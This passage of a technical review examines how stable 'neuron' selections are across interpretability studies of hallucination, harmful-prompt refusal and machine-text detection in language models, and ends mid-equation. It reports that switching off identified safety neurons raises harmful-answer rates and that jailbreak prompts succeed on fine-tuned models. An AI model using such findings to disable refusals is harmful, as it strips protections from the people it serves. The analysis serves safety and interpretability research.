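Cavus and colleagues proposed five diagnostics for claims that a few neurons encode a behaviour, and applied them to H-Neurons. They used up to 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open, and fitted an L1 probe with $C = 1.0$ to all 348,160 neurons. They labelled whole responses, whereas Gao and colleagues labelled individual tokens. The probes kept four to ten neurons.

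The first three diagnostics look at one dataset at a time:

| Diagnostic | What it measures | Cause for concern | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Selected neurons that correlate above 0.7, in absolute value, with an unselected one | More than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Bootstrap stability | Average overlap between fits to five bootstrap resamples | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
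| L1 against L2 | Selected neurons that are also among the equally many largest weights of an L2 probe | Below 50% | 1 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

All three datasets fail all three tests, though BioASQ only narrowly fails the second. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are rules of thumb, so the measured values matter more than whether a dataset passes.

The bootstrap overlaps mean that a refit keeps about 64% of the neurons on TriviaQA, 82% on BioASQ and 62% on NQ-Open. If every selected neuron had one equally good substitute, two resamples of the same dataset would agree on about two-thirds of the neurons, an overlap of 0.50. The TriviaQA and NQ-Open figures are close to that. But a mixture of a few fixed neurons and a few from larger clusters would give the same average, so this does not prove that the neurons come in pairs. The estimates are also rough, because five fits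 give only ten pairs to compare and two sets of four neurons can only have an overlap of 0, 0.14, 0.33, 0.6 or 1.

The disagreement with L2 is more extreme: only 3 of the 22 selected neurons have top-ranked L2 weights. Cavus and colleagues call this the signature of L1 selection from correlated clusters. Clusters would produce this result because L2 divides a cluster's weight among its members. If ten similar neurons carry a total weight of 1, each gets about 0.1 and ranks below a lone neuron with a weight of 0.3, even though the cluster matters more. But this comparison changes the selection rule, so it can't show how often L1 would repeat its own choice, and L1 could still select the same 22 neurons on every fit.

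Cavus and colleagues could have tested this more directly, because they ran the whole TriviaQA experiment twice on Gemma 3 4B, with freshly generated answers. One run selected nine neurons (AUROC 0.811) and the other ten (0.820), but they do not report how many neurons the two runs share. The runs must share at least two, because neuron 4146 in layer 16 and neuron 3593 in layer 26 each appear in one comparison that used the first run and one that used the second, judging by the set sizes that the reported overlaps imply.

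### Overlap across datasets, and what a tiny p-value means

In the fifth diagnostic, Cavus and colleagues repeat the selection on other datasets and models, and consider an average overlap near zero a concern. Within Gemma 3 4B, the sets selected on TriviaQA and BioASQ share four neurons (an overlap of 0.29), those on TriviaQA and NQ-Open share one (0.08), and those on BioASQ and NQ-Open share none. They also compared the TriviaQA neurons with those selected on BioASQ in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, and found three in common (0.23).

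They describe these overlaps as significant, with p-values of $2.4 \times 10^{-17}$ for the four shared neurons and $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ for the single one. Each p-value is the probability of sharing at least that many neurons if both sets were drawn at random from all 348,160. Random sets of ten and four neurons would share an average of $10 \times 4 / 348{,}160$, or about 0.0001. A single shared neuron therefore gives a p-value of about 0.0001, even though nine of the ten TriviaQA neurons are missing from the NQ-Open set.

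Suppose instead that 100 neurons carry the signal and that each fit picks from them at random. Sets of ten and four would then share at least one neuron about 35% of the time, and each such overlap would have a p-value of about 0.0001 or less. Random picks of ten and eight neurons from a common pool of 20 would share four on average, which is as many as TriviaQA and BioASQ share. The p-values rule out a selection that ignores the labels, but a much less stable method than this one would pass the same test.

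The probes' performance carried over to other datasets better than the selection of neurons did. Cavus and colleagues tested each probe on the other two datasets without refitting it, and the six AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. The NQ-Open probe scored 0.81 on BioASQ, although the sets of neurons selected on those two datasets don't overlap. It ranked the BioASQ answers well, but its classification threshold was wrong for them, so its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) was only 0.54.

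Probes transferred less well in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026), which trained H-Neuron classifiers in six domains, including law, finance, moral reasoning and code vulnerabilities, on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. The six transfers in Gemma 3 4B have a higher average, 0.73, probably because all three of its datasets test factual recall. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different populations of neurons. They may be right, but failed transfer is only indirect evidence. The NQ-Open and BioASQ sets show that a probe can transfer without any shared neurons, and a probe could also fail to transfer because the same neurons need different weights.

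### The suppression test on H-Neurons

The remaining diagnostic tests whether changing the selected neurons affects the model more than changing random neurons in the same layers. Cavus and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by 0, 1 or 2 and measured accuracy on 500 held-out questions, with five seeds.

| Model and dataset | Unchanged | H-Neurons at zero | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
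|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Suppressing nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 2.4 percentage points ($p < 0.001$ in a paired test on the same questions). The drop in MedGemma was 0.9 points ($p = 0.026$ in the same test). Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons have a causal effect that random neurons do not reproduce.

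The results for random neurons make this less convincing. On TriviaQA, suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, leaving a difference of only 1.0 point between suppressing them and suppressing the H-Neurons. On BioASQ, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a larger change than suppressing the H-Neurons caused. The reported p-values compare the model with suppressed H-Neurons to the unchanged model, not to the model with suppressed random neurons. Doubling the H-Neurons' activations also lowered accuracy in both models, which would be expected if any disturbance to these neurons does some damage. Cavus and colleagues note that they did not check for a general loss of ability.

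### NeST's safety neurons

Behrouzi and colleagues, whose study is the only one of the three to concern harmfulness, use a different selection rule. They keep the neurons whose positive weights are unusually large within a layer's probe, with a threshold of three standard deviations above the average in the main experiments. They ran two stability tests on ten models. In the first, they changed only the random seed for training the probe. In the second, they kept the benign prompts and the probe's configuration fixed and took the harmful prompts from either CatHarmfulQA or the LLM-LAT dataset.

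| Model | Overlap with a new seed | Overlap with a new harmful dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.905 | 0.908 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.876 | 0.949 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.633 | 0.839 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.674 | 0.933 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.735 | 0.893 |
| Phi-4 | 0.684 | 0.917 |
| gemma-2b-it | 0.789 | 0.887 |
| gemma-7b-it | 0.859 | 0.843 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.694 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.831 | 0.915 |
| Average | 0.768 | 0.902 |

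On average, therefore, about 87% of the selected neurons stay the same when the seed changes, and about 95% when the harmful dataset changes. These overlaps suggest that the part of the weights the data leave undetermined, which Zhao and colleagues object to, is fairly small in practice. It still matters, because more than a fifth of the selected neurons in Qwen2.5-7B changed even with the same prompts and activations.

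Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the seed differences mainly to redundant neurons and neurons near the threshold. A rough calculation supports the second explanation. When they give every selected neuron its own update, they train 5.7 million parameters in Qwen2.5-7B. Each update is a vector of 3,584 numbers, so about 1,600 of the model's 1,060,864 neurons, or 0.15%, must have passed the threshold. That is close to the 0.135% of values that lie more than three standard deviations above the mean in a normal distribution. The selected neurons in this model may therefore be the upper tail of a smooth distribution, with no gap between them and the rest.

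A hard threshold on a smooth distribution makes the selected set sensitive to small changes. If the weights from two fits are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.985, only about 78% of the neurons above the threshold in one fit are also above it in the other. That corresponds to an overlap of about 0.63, the figure for Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same arithmetic gives about 680 selected neurons out of 262,144, or 0.26%, nearly twice the share expected under a normal distribution. More of its neurons stand out clearly, which may be why it has the highest seed overlap of the ten models.

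### Why would a new seed change more than a new dataset?

In nine of the ten models, replacing the harmful prompts changed the set of selected neurons less than retraining the probe on the same prompts. Behrouzi and colleagues take the high overlap in selected neurons across datasets as evidence that these neurons respond to harmfulness in general, but this doesn't explain why retraining changed the set more. Two features of the experiment might explain it, but the researchers tested neither, so what follows is inference.

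One is a shared initialisation. The seed normally sets the probe's starting weights, and part of those weights can remain after training when neurons outnumber prompts. The seed test changes that part. The dataset test kept the probe's configuration fixed, presumably including the seed, so that part would be the same in both of its fits. Under the normal approximation above, it would have to account for only about 1.5% of the variance in the weights to bring the overlap down to 0.63. The order in which the probe sees the prompts may also depend on the seed and could have a similar effect.

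If this explanation is right, starting every weight at zero and fixing the prompt order should raise the overlap between seeds to nearly 1. Changing the seed and the harmful dataset together should give an average overlap no higher than the roughly 0.77 from changing the seed alone. The 0.90 figure would then overstate how stable the selection is when the probe is fitted again independently.

The other feature is that both fits in the dataset test use the same benign set, which consists of reasoning problems from Natural Reasoning. A neuron that is active on short, direct requests but not on reasoning problems would help in both fits, whatever the requests were about. This could help explain why the dataset overlap is as high as 0.90. It cannot explain why the seed overlap is lower, because the two fits in the seed test also share their benign prompts, along with all their harmful ones.

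The BERT study offers a loose check on this second idea. It selected neurons separately for six text generators, each time contrasting machine-written text with human text from the same collection. The neurons selected consistently for one generator had an average overlap of only 0.07 with those for another, so a common source for one class does not guarantee a high overlap. The check is loose because the study uses L1 selection, and because the six text generators may differ more than two lists of harmful questions do.

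Of the two explanations, only the shared initialisation accounts for the order of the figures. The shared benign set leaves it unclear what the neurons respond to, because the selection can stay similar when the harmful prompts change and still depend on the contrast with reasoning problems. Repeating the dataset test with different seeds, and then with different benign prompts, would separate the two effects, but it would still cover only one pair of harmful datasets. Measuring how much the neurons overlap across many kinds of harm would require more datasets.

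### L1 probes for machine-written text in BERT

The BERT study shows how stable L1 selection can be under favourable conditions. For each text, it records the vector after each of BERT's 12 layers for the marker token at the start of the text. Each vector has 768 coordinates, for a total of 9,216. The study calls these coordinates neurons, but they are in the residual stream, not the feed-forward layers.

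For each of six text generators, the paper uses 7,500 texts, half of them written by humans. It splits the texts into five parts and trains on four, holding out each part in turn. It does this for three random splits, which gives 15 fits per generator, each on 6,000 texts. An L1 probe with $C = 0.005$ selects 58 to 85 coordinates on average. The average overlap between fits ranges from 0.67 for GPT-2's texts to 0.76 for GPT-4's, so a refit keeps 80% to 87% of the selected coordinates.

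For GPT-2's texts, each fit selects 85 coordinates on average, but the 15 fits together select 146 different ones. Only 60 of those are selected in at least 12 fits.

These figures come from a setting chosen for its stability. Before the main analysis, the study tried six values of $C$ and six sample sizes. Among the combinations that selected at least 50 coordinates, it used the one with the highest overlap for the least stable generator. The other combinations better indicate how an untuned probe would behave. The table gives the range of overlaps across the six generators.

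| $C$ | 500 texts | 1,000 texts | 2,000 texts | 7,500 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Nothing selected | 0.14–0.50 | 0.46–0.62 | 0.68–0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.13–0.34 | 0.31–0.46 | 0.37–0.52 | 0.58–0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.13–0.28 | 0.17–0.31 | 0.44–0.54 |

Overlap was higher with more texts and with a stronger penalty. An even stronger penalty, $C = 0.001$, gave overlaps of 0.81 to 0.93 with 7,500 texts, but selected only 13 to 22 coordinates. With 500 texts, every setting that selected anything had an overlap of 0.34 or less, so a refit kept at most about half of the coordinates.

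Part of the improvement with sample size may come from reusing the same texts. The study could not test samples of 10,000 because that would have exhausted the pool, which presumably held about 10,000 texts per generator. Two random samples of 7,500 from such a pool (right-hand column) share about 75% of their texts, while two samples of 500 (left-hand column) share about 5%.

Changing the selection rule had a larger effect than refitting. The study also selected coordinates by how well each one separates the two classes, measured by AUROC, and these sets overlapped with the L1 sets by only 0.05 to 0.19. For some generators, the difference in set size explains much of the low overlap, since the AUROC rule kept up to 784 coordinates. Size can't explain it for GPT-2's texts, where the two rules kept 86 and 85 coordinates and still shared fewer than a third.

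### What patching the probe's input can show

The BERT study then tests whether the selected coordinates affect a second probe, which has an L2 penalty and uses all 9,216 coordinates. The study uses activation patching, replacing the selected coordinates of a human text with their values from a machine-written text on the same kind of subject. A text "flips" if the second probe then classifies it differently. Between 1.1% and 8.2% of human texts flipped, 10 to 16 times as many as with the same number of random coordinates. Patching in the other direction flipped 0.7% to 5.7% of machine-written texts, 7 to 12 times the random rate.

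Ablation had much less effect. Replacing the selected coordinates with their average values lowered the second probe's accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five generators, and by 1.06 points for the sixth, Cohere. The study concludes that the other 9,000 or so coordinates contain enough copies of the signal to keep the accuracy up. In line with this, a probe that reads only the consistently selected coordinates reaches 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for the probe that reads all of them.

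The study calls these interventions causal, but they edit stored vectors after BERT has finished running, so changing a coordinate from layer 3 has no effect on the recorded values from layer 4 onwards. Only the output of the second probe can change. That probe multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so editing a coordinate flips its prediction on more texts if the coordinate has a large weight and differs a lot between the two classes. L1 selection already favours coordinates that separate the classes. The flip rates confirm that two probes trained on the same texts rely on some of the same coordinates, but they give no evidence about whether BERT uses those coordinates.

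### Comparing the three studies

| | Cavus and colleagues | Behrouzi and colleagues, new seed | Behrouzi and colleagues, new dataset | The BERT study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Hallucination | Harmfulness | Harmfulness | Machine-written text |
| Selection rule | L1 | Thresholded probe | Thresholded probe | L1, with $C$ tuned for stability |
| Candidates ($p$) | 348,160 | 1,060,864 in Qwen2.5-7B | 1,060,864 in Qwen2.5-7B | 9,216 |
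| Examples per fit ($n$) | Up to 2,000 questions | Three harmful collections and as many benign prompts | One harmful collection and a fixed benign set | 6,000 texts |
| What changed | Bootstrap resample | Probe's random seed | Source of harmful prompts | Training split |
| Overlap | 0.45–0.69 | 0.63–0.91 | 0.84–0.95 | 0.67–0.76 |
| Share retained | 62–82% | 78–95% | 91–97% | 80–87% |
| Overlap by chance | About 0.00001 | About 0.001 | About 0.001 | 0.003–0.005 |

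These overlaps are not a fair way to rank the methods, because the studies changed different amounts of data. The seed test changed no data. In the BERT study, two training sets share about 79% of their texts on average. A bootstrap resample contains about 63% of the original questions, some of them repeated, and two resamples share about 63% of their distinct questions. Cavus and colleagues therefore gave their L1 probes a harder test, and they also had far fewer examples per neuron.

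Given that, their overlap of 0.69 on BioASQ is surprisingly high. The probe separates the classes very well there (AUROC 0.97), which may make the choice of neurons clearer. Harmful prompts are often just as easy to tell from benign ones, but the BERT results give little reason to expect similar stability for them. Cohere's texts are the hardest of the six to detect, with an AUROC of 0.968, yet their overlap of 0.75 is well above the 0.67 for GPT-2's texts, which have an AUROC of 0.992. GPT-4's texts, the easiest to detect, never reached an overlap above 0.32 with 500 examples.

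The number of examples looks like a better guide. Zhao and colleagues select safety neurons with 400 labelled prompts. They do not use an L1 probe, but the closest evidence for one fitted to that many prompts is the 500-text column for BERT, where refitting on fresh data replaced at least half of the selected neurons and usually more. A language model with a million candidate neurons would give the probe more substitutes, so the share replaced could well be higher.

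Jiao and colleagues use many more training examples per coordinate than any of the three studies, which should favour stability. They fit their L1 probes to about 190,000 examples, and by their count Llama-3.2-1B has only about 33,000 coordinates, spread over separate probes for each layer. But they also use a weak penalty and keep hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and in BERT weaker penalties consistently lowered the overlap. Refitting their probes on separate halves of the training data would show which effect is stronger.

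## Do different harm categories, languages, layers and models give the same neurons?

Behrouzi and colleagues compared the neurons selected from two collections of harmful questions and found an average overlap of 0.90. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, compared ten collections and concluded that current techniques "fail to reliably identify a stable, dataset-agnostic safety region". Neither study used an L1 penalty. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from how each team measured overlap.

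### Ten datasets and four methods

Li and colleagues argue that if a model has a safety region, a method for finding it should return nearly the same region whichever harmful prompts it is given. They tested four published methods on several models each. The models had 7 to 13 billion parameters, or as few as 2 billion for one method. The researchers ran each method on the dataset from its original paper and on nine samples drawn mostly from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large collection of questions and answers labelled for harm. Overlap here is the number of items selected with all ten datasets divided by the number selected with at least one.

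They then ran each method on ordinary instructions, subtracted whatever it selected from each of the ten sets, and measured the overlap again.

| Method | What it selects | Overlap of ten sets | Overlap after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights whose removal changes the loss most | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights whose removal changes the output most | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
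| SafeNeuron | Rows and columns of weight matrices | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights of a small add-on trained for safety | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| SafeLayer | A run of consecutive layers | No region found | No region found |

The size of the region affects these figures. On Llama-2-7B, the overlap for SNIP rises from 0.29 with the top 1% of weights to 0.42 with the top 9%. NLSR's result of 0.01 on Mistral-7B may partly reflect training noise, because NLSR trains a new add-on for each dataset while the other methods score a fixed model.

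SafeNeuron is the closest of these to the methods covered so far. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Tripwire*, introduced it in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*. Their "neurons" are rows and columns of weight matrices in both the attention and feed-forward parts. For each harmful prompt, the method estimates how much a layer's output would change without each neuron, and lists the 1,000 or 2,000 neurons in each matrix with the largest effect. A safety neuron is one that is on the list for every harmful prompt in the dataset. Li and colleagues used 200 harmful prompts in their tests.

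This calculation uses no benign prompts, so a neuron that matters for every kind of prompt also qualifies. The fall in overlap after the subtraction gives a lower limit on how common such neurons are. Suppose that 100 neurons appear in at least one of the ten sets for Llama-3-8B. An overlap of 0.58 means 58 of them appear in all ten. To lower the overlap to 0.19, the subtraction has to remove at least 48 of those 58, which leaves 10 out of 52. If it also removes neurons outside the 58, it has to remove more of the 58 to reach the same overlap.

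| Model | Overlap of ten sets | After subtraction | Shared neurons that ordinary prompts also select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.62 | 0.16 | At least 88% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.58 | 0.19 | At least 83% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.17 | At least 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.14 | At least 82% |

Most of the neurons that stay the same across the ten datasets are therefore general-purpose. The neurons selected only for harmful prompts are much less stable.

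### Two datasets against ten

Adding a dataset can only lower the overlap or leave it unchanged, because a new set can only remove neurons from the shared group or add neurons to the total. How far the overlap falls depends on which neurons vary. The table below compares two invented cases that both start at an overlap of 0.90. In one, each of 1,000 neurons has a 95% chance of appearing in each set. In the other, 900 neurons appear in every set, and another 200 borderline neurons each have a 50% chance of appearing in each set.

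| Number of datasets | All neurons vary slightly | Fixed core with borderline neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

If ten datasets differed from each other as much as the two that Behrouzi and colleagues used, an overlap of 0.90 between two sets could fall to between about 0.60 and 0.82 across all ten. SafeNeuron's overlaps of 0.48 to 0.62 are near or below the bottom of that range. The number of datasets could explain nearly all of the difference between the studies if every neuron varies slightly, but much less if most of the variation comes from borderline neurons, as Behrouzi and colleagues believe.

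Li and colleagues also tracked the overlap while adding one dataset at a time, using SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B with the general-purpose neurons subtracted. When they started with the original paper's dataset, the tenth dataset lowered the overlap by only 3.3%, and the overlap seemed to level off. When they added the original dataset last, it lowered the overlap by 23.7%. Both sequences end with the same ten datasets and the same overlap of 0.19. The overlap may therefore level off only because the latest dataset resembles the earlier ones.

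In the second sequence, most of the fall in overlap came from drawing different prompts from one collection rather than from changing the source. If the last step reduced the overlap by 23.7% to 0.19, the nine samples from PKU-SafeRLHF must have had an overlap of about 0.25 among themselves, even though their prompts had nearly identical average meanings according to a text-embedding model.

### Selection rules and shared benign prompts

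SafeNeuron selects a neuron only if it makes the list for every prompt. This could produce the sensitivity, because a neuron that is important for almost every harmful prompt can still drop out of many sets. Suppose a neuron makes the list for 99.9% of harmful prompts. Its chance of making the list for all 200 is $0.999^{200}$, or 0.82. If every neuron were like this one, two datasets would have an overlap of 0.69 and ten would have an overlap of 0.14, about what Li and colleagues found after the subtraction. Behrouzi and colleagues' probe combines all the prompts into one weight per neuron, so a single unusual prompt has little influence.

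Both teams kept their benign data fixed. The shared reasoning problems may have raised the overlap that Behrouzi and colleagues found. Li and colleagues, however, used their ordinary instructions only to decide which neurons to subtract, and this lowered the overlap by removing many of the neurons that all ten sets had in common.

Behrouzi and colleagues subtract nothing, so SafeNeuron's 0.48 to 0.62 is the closer comparison for their 0.90. The comparison is still imperfect because their probe already gives little weight to neurons that are equally active on harmful prompts and reasoning problems.

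### Single categories of harm

The datasets so far mixed many kinds of harm, but Li and colleagues also built datasets that each covered one category, such as drugs, cybercrime or human trafficking. They used 12 categories for SafeNeuron and five for SNIP and Wanda, and again subtracted the parts that each method selects for ordinary instructions.

The overlaps varied more from pair to pair than they had with mixed datasets. For SNIP and Wanda, categories with similar prompts tended to give similar regions, with a correlation of 0.51 to 0.77 between prompt similarity and region overlap. For SafeNeuron the correlation was only 0.12 to 0.28, so prompt similarity accounts for at most 8% of the variation in overlap. Li and colleagues suggest that SafeNeuron may depend more on patterns internal to the model than on what the prompts mean. SafeNeuron's all-prompts rule could also explain the weak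 correlation, because a few individual prompts could hide a real effect of topic.

The evidence for SNIP and Wanda is also weaker than the correlations suggest. Five categories give only ten pairs, and the correlations for SNIP on Llama-2-7B have p-values of 0.10 to 0.13. More basically, each category had only one dataset. Without a second sample of drug prompts, for example, we cannot tell whether the drug and cybercrime sets differ because of their topics or because any two samples would differ. The mixed datasets suggest that sampling alone could account for much of the difference.

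### Languages

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues applied their selection rule to harmful prompts in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. In three models, two languages typically shared less than 30% of their safety neurons. The percentage is a share of one language's set, so for sets of equal size, 30% corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 0.18.

The ten English datasets provide a baseline for this figure. In the same three models, SafeNeuron's overlap across all ten was at least 0.57. Any two of those datasets must overlap at least that much, so they share at least about 73% of their neurons. If the two analyses used similar thresholds, changing the language replaces far more neurons than changing the English prompts.

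Zhao, Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety abilities do not transfer between languages. But they select neurons without using benign prompts, so the set for Thai can include neurons that process Thai text on any topic. They note that language-processing neurons overlap more across languages than safety neurons do, which counts against language processing as the reason the safety sets differ. Removing each language's general-purpose neurons from its safety set would test this more directly.

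Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) made that subtraction in *Who Transfers Safety?*, which emphasises what languages have in common. They considered only attention neurons, again defined as rows and columns of weight matrices. In each layer of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, they listed the 3% of neurons with the largest average effect on the model's output for harmful prompts, then removed those that were also in the top 3% for ordinary prompts. The two lists overlapped by more than 90%, so fewer than 0.3% of the neurons remained. This fits the results for SafeNeuron, where general-purpose neurons also dominated. Because the lists were nearly identical, neurons close to the cut-off would end up among those that remained.

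Zhang and colleagues call a neuron shared if it remains on the list for both English and another language, such as Korean, Bengali or Nepali. Switching off the shared neurons raised the rate of harmful answers in the other languages by 6 to 12 percentage points, while switching off random neurons raised it by at most 1.4 points. They infer that refusals in these languages depend heavily on neurons shared with English. Switching off each language's full set of safety neurons raised the rate by an average of 26 to 37 points, which suggests that the unshared neurons also contribute substantially to refusals. However, that average covers a slightly different group of languages, and the effects of switching off shared and unshared neurons need not add up. The two studies are therefore compatible, because the shared neurons can be a minority of the safety neurons and still affect refusals in all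 the languages.

The overlap between languages may also depend on the layer. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), which examines learned features instead of neurons, reports overlaps of at most 0.096 between languages in early layers and a sharp rise in the middle layers. In late layers, English overlapped least with the other languages, by at most 0.033 in Llama and 0.125 in Qwen. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that English anchors safety in every language, at least near the output.

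Comparisons between text and images give equally mixed results. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that text and image risks share 70% to 80% of their safety neurons within a language. By contrast, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 48 to 130 safety neurons for text in each of ten models, but at most nine for images. Its counts cover a much narrower group because its method keeps only neurons that pass a causal test.

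### Early, middle or late layers?

Researchers also disagree about how deep in the model these neurons are. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues place them in the first several layers, while Zhao and colleagues, in *Tripwire*, find almost none there and most in the middle and upper layers. Li, Zhang and colleagues find a narrow band in the middle. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, trace harmful output mainly to late layers.

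| Study | Where the neurons or effects are | How the researchers located them |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Zhang and colleagues | First 10 of 32 layers in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, first 16 of 32 in Llama-3-8B | Switched off safety neurons layer by layer until refusals collapsed |
| Zhao and colleagues (*Tripwire*) | Peak in layers 12–16 of 32 in both Llama models, and 15–21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B | Ranked the neurons of all layers together, using the last prompt token |
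| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Narrow band of middle layers | Applied a cut-off in each layer, then tested the survivors one by one |
| Ganguli and Moraffah | Layers 20–26 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Replaced activations and measured the change in the next token |

Differences between models cannot explain all of this, because Llama-2-7B appears in the first two rows and versions of Qwen2.5-7B appear in the second and fourth. The methods differ in several ways that could change the apparent location.

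**Cut-offs.** Behrouzi and colleagues use a separate cut-off for each layer, so the presence of selected neurons in a layer is weak evidence of how much that layer contributes. Suppose two layers have 10,000 neurons each, and the neurons that best separate harmful from benign prompts are all in the second. The top neurons in a single ranking of all 20,000 would come from the second layer. A cut-off at three standard deviations above each layer's average would keep about 14 neurons from each layer, if the scores are normally distributed. Li, Zhang and colleagues also begin with separate cut-offs, but their middle band appears only after the causal test.

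*Tripwire* and the study by Li, Zhang and colleagues both read only the last token, which can undercount safety neurons in early layers. An early-layer neuron might respond strongly to the word "bomb" in the middle of a prompt, but attention has had few layers in which to carry that information to the last token, so reading only that token would miss the neuron. Taking the maximum over all tokens, as Behrouzi and colleagues do, would catch it. Combining that maximum with a single ranking across layers would show whether early layers really contain few safety neurons.

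There is some evidence that this information moves towards the end of the prompt in later layers. Ganguli and Moraffah replaced the activations in one quarter of each prompt at a time. In early layers, replacing the second or third quarter had a small effect on the output. In late layers, the effect was much larger and came mainly from replacing the final quarter.

SafeLayer, the method for which Li and colleagues found no region, points to the middle layers for a similar reason. Its first stage compares the last-token vectors for harmful and ordinary prompts. In all four models tested, these vectors were similar in the first few layers, began to separate in the middle layers, and then stayed apart. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with all ten datasets. The second stage looks for the exact boundaries of the region by scaling groups of layers up or down and counting needless refusals.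 Its results changed with the dataset, and the new datasets gave several different upper boundaries for Llama-2-7B, at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29. The approximate depth at which harmful and ordinary prompts separate at the last token is therefore much more stable than any precise region.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues switched off safety neurons layer by layer, once starting from the first layer and once starting from the last. Refusals broke down after 10 to 16 layers when they started from the first layer, but only after nearly all the safety neurons were off when they started from the last. This is good evidence that the model needs the early neurons, but weaker evidence that harm recognition happens there, since every later layer works with what the early layers pass on. Damage in layer 5 of Llama-2-7B affects the next 27 layers, while damage in layer 30 affects only two.

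A neuron that responds to a harmful request does not necessarily help produce the refusal. *Tripwire* looks for neurons that distinguish between prompts. Ganguli and Moraffah measure changes in the next token, which favours layers that prepare the response. They report a similar rise in late layers when they replace small blocks of coordinates, which they call neurons, but the rise is not statistically significant in most of the models.

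Their result for whole layers is also puzzling. They describe replacing all of a layer's hidden states with those from a harmless prompt. If this replaced the whole residual stream, the rest of the model would compute exactly what it computes for the harmless prompt, so the effect would be the same at every layer. But they found almost no effect in the middle layers and a negative one in the last, so the replacement was probably only partial, which makes the late peak harder to interpret.

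A search based on activations can find "harm neurons" in many layers after the one that first detected harm, because the residual stream carries the signal forward. Suppose a neuron in layer 12 adds a vector $v$ to the residual stream whenever a prompt is harmful. Unless another layer cancels it, $v$ is still there at layer 20. A layer-20 neuron with input weights $u$ then receives an extra input of roughly $u \cdot v$ on harmful prompts, ignoring the rescaling that models apply before each layer. If $u \cdot v$ is positive, the neuron's activation will track harm even if the neuron has some other function.

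All four locations could therefore be partly right. Early layers may register harmful words, middle layers may collect that information at the last token, and late layers may turn it into a response. Ganguli and Moraffah propose a similar sequence. Testing this would require applying the different selection methods to the same model and prompts.

### Fine-tuned versions and unrelated models

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so neuron 500 of layer 10 begins with the same weights in both. If fine-tuning changes those weights only slightly, the neuron should keep much the same role. Behrouzi and colleagues relied on this when they selected neurons in ten base models and then retrained the neurons with the same layer and index numbers in ten fine-tuned versions, which specialised in areas such as Russian, medicine, finance and programming. The average share of jailbreak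 prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 53.8% to 0.8%.

This shows that retraining the old neurons is enough to restore refusals. Behrouzi and colleagues did not fit a new probe on the fine-tuned model, so we don't know whether it would have selected the same neurons. They also did not compare the result with retraining random neurons in the fine-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison in their own experiments, and retraining random neurons worked surprisingly well. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the rate of harmful answers on one benchmark from 30.2% to 5.2%, while retraining their selected English safety neurons cut it to 0.2%. The choice of neurons clearly mattered, but a large improvement after retraining is not by itself evidence that the right neurons were selected.

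The most direct comparison of selected sets comes from L1 probes for hallucination. Cavus and colleagues compared the neurons selected on trivia questions in Gemma 3 4B with those selected on biomedical questions. The trivia set shared four neurons with the biomedical set from the same model and three with the biomedical set from MedGemma, a fine-tuned variant. Because the sets are so small, this is only weak evidence that fine-tuning changes the selection less than a new dataset does. For harmfulness, Li, Zhang and colleagues studied Qwen3.5-9B and its reasoning variant but report only the number of safety neurons in each (100 and 130), not how many they share.

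Index numbers mean nothing across models that developers trained separately. The order of the neurons within a feed-forward layer is arbitrary, as the formula for that layer shows. Let $\Pi$ be a matrix that shuffles the neurons into a new order. Applying the same shuffle to both input matrices and undoing it in the output matrix gives

$$W_{\text{down}}\Pi^{\top}\left(\sigma(\Pi W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (\Pi W_{\text{up}}\,x)\right) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\right),$$

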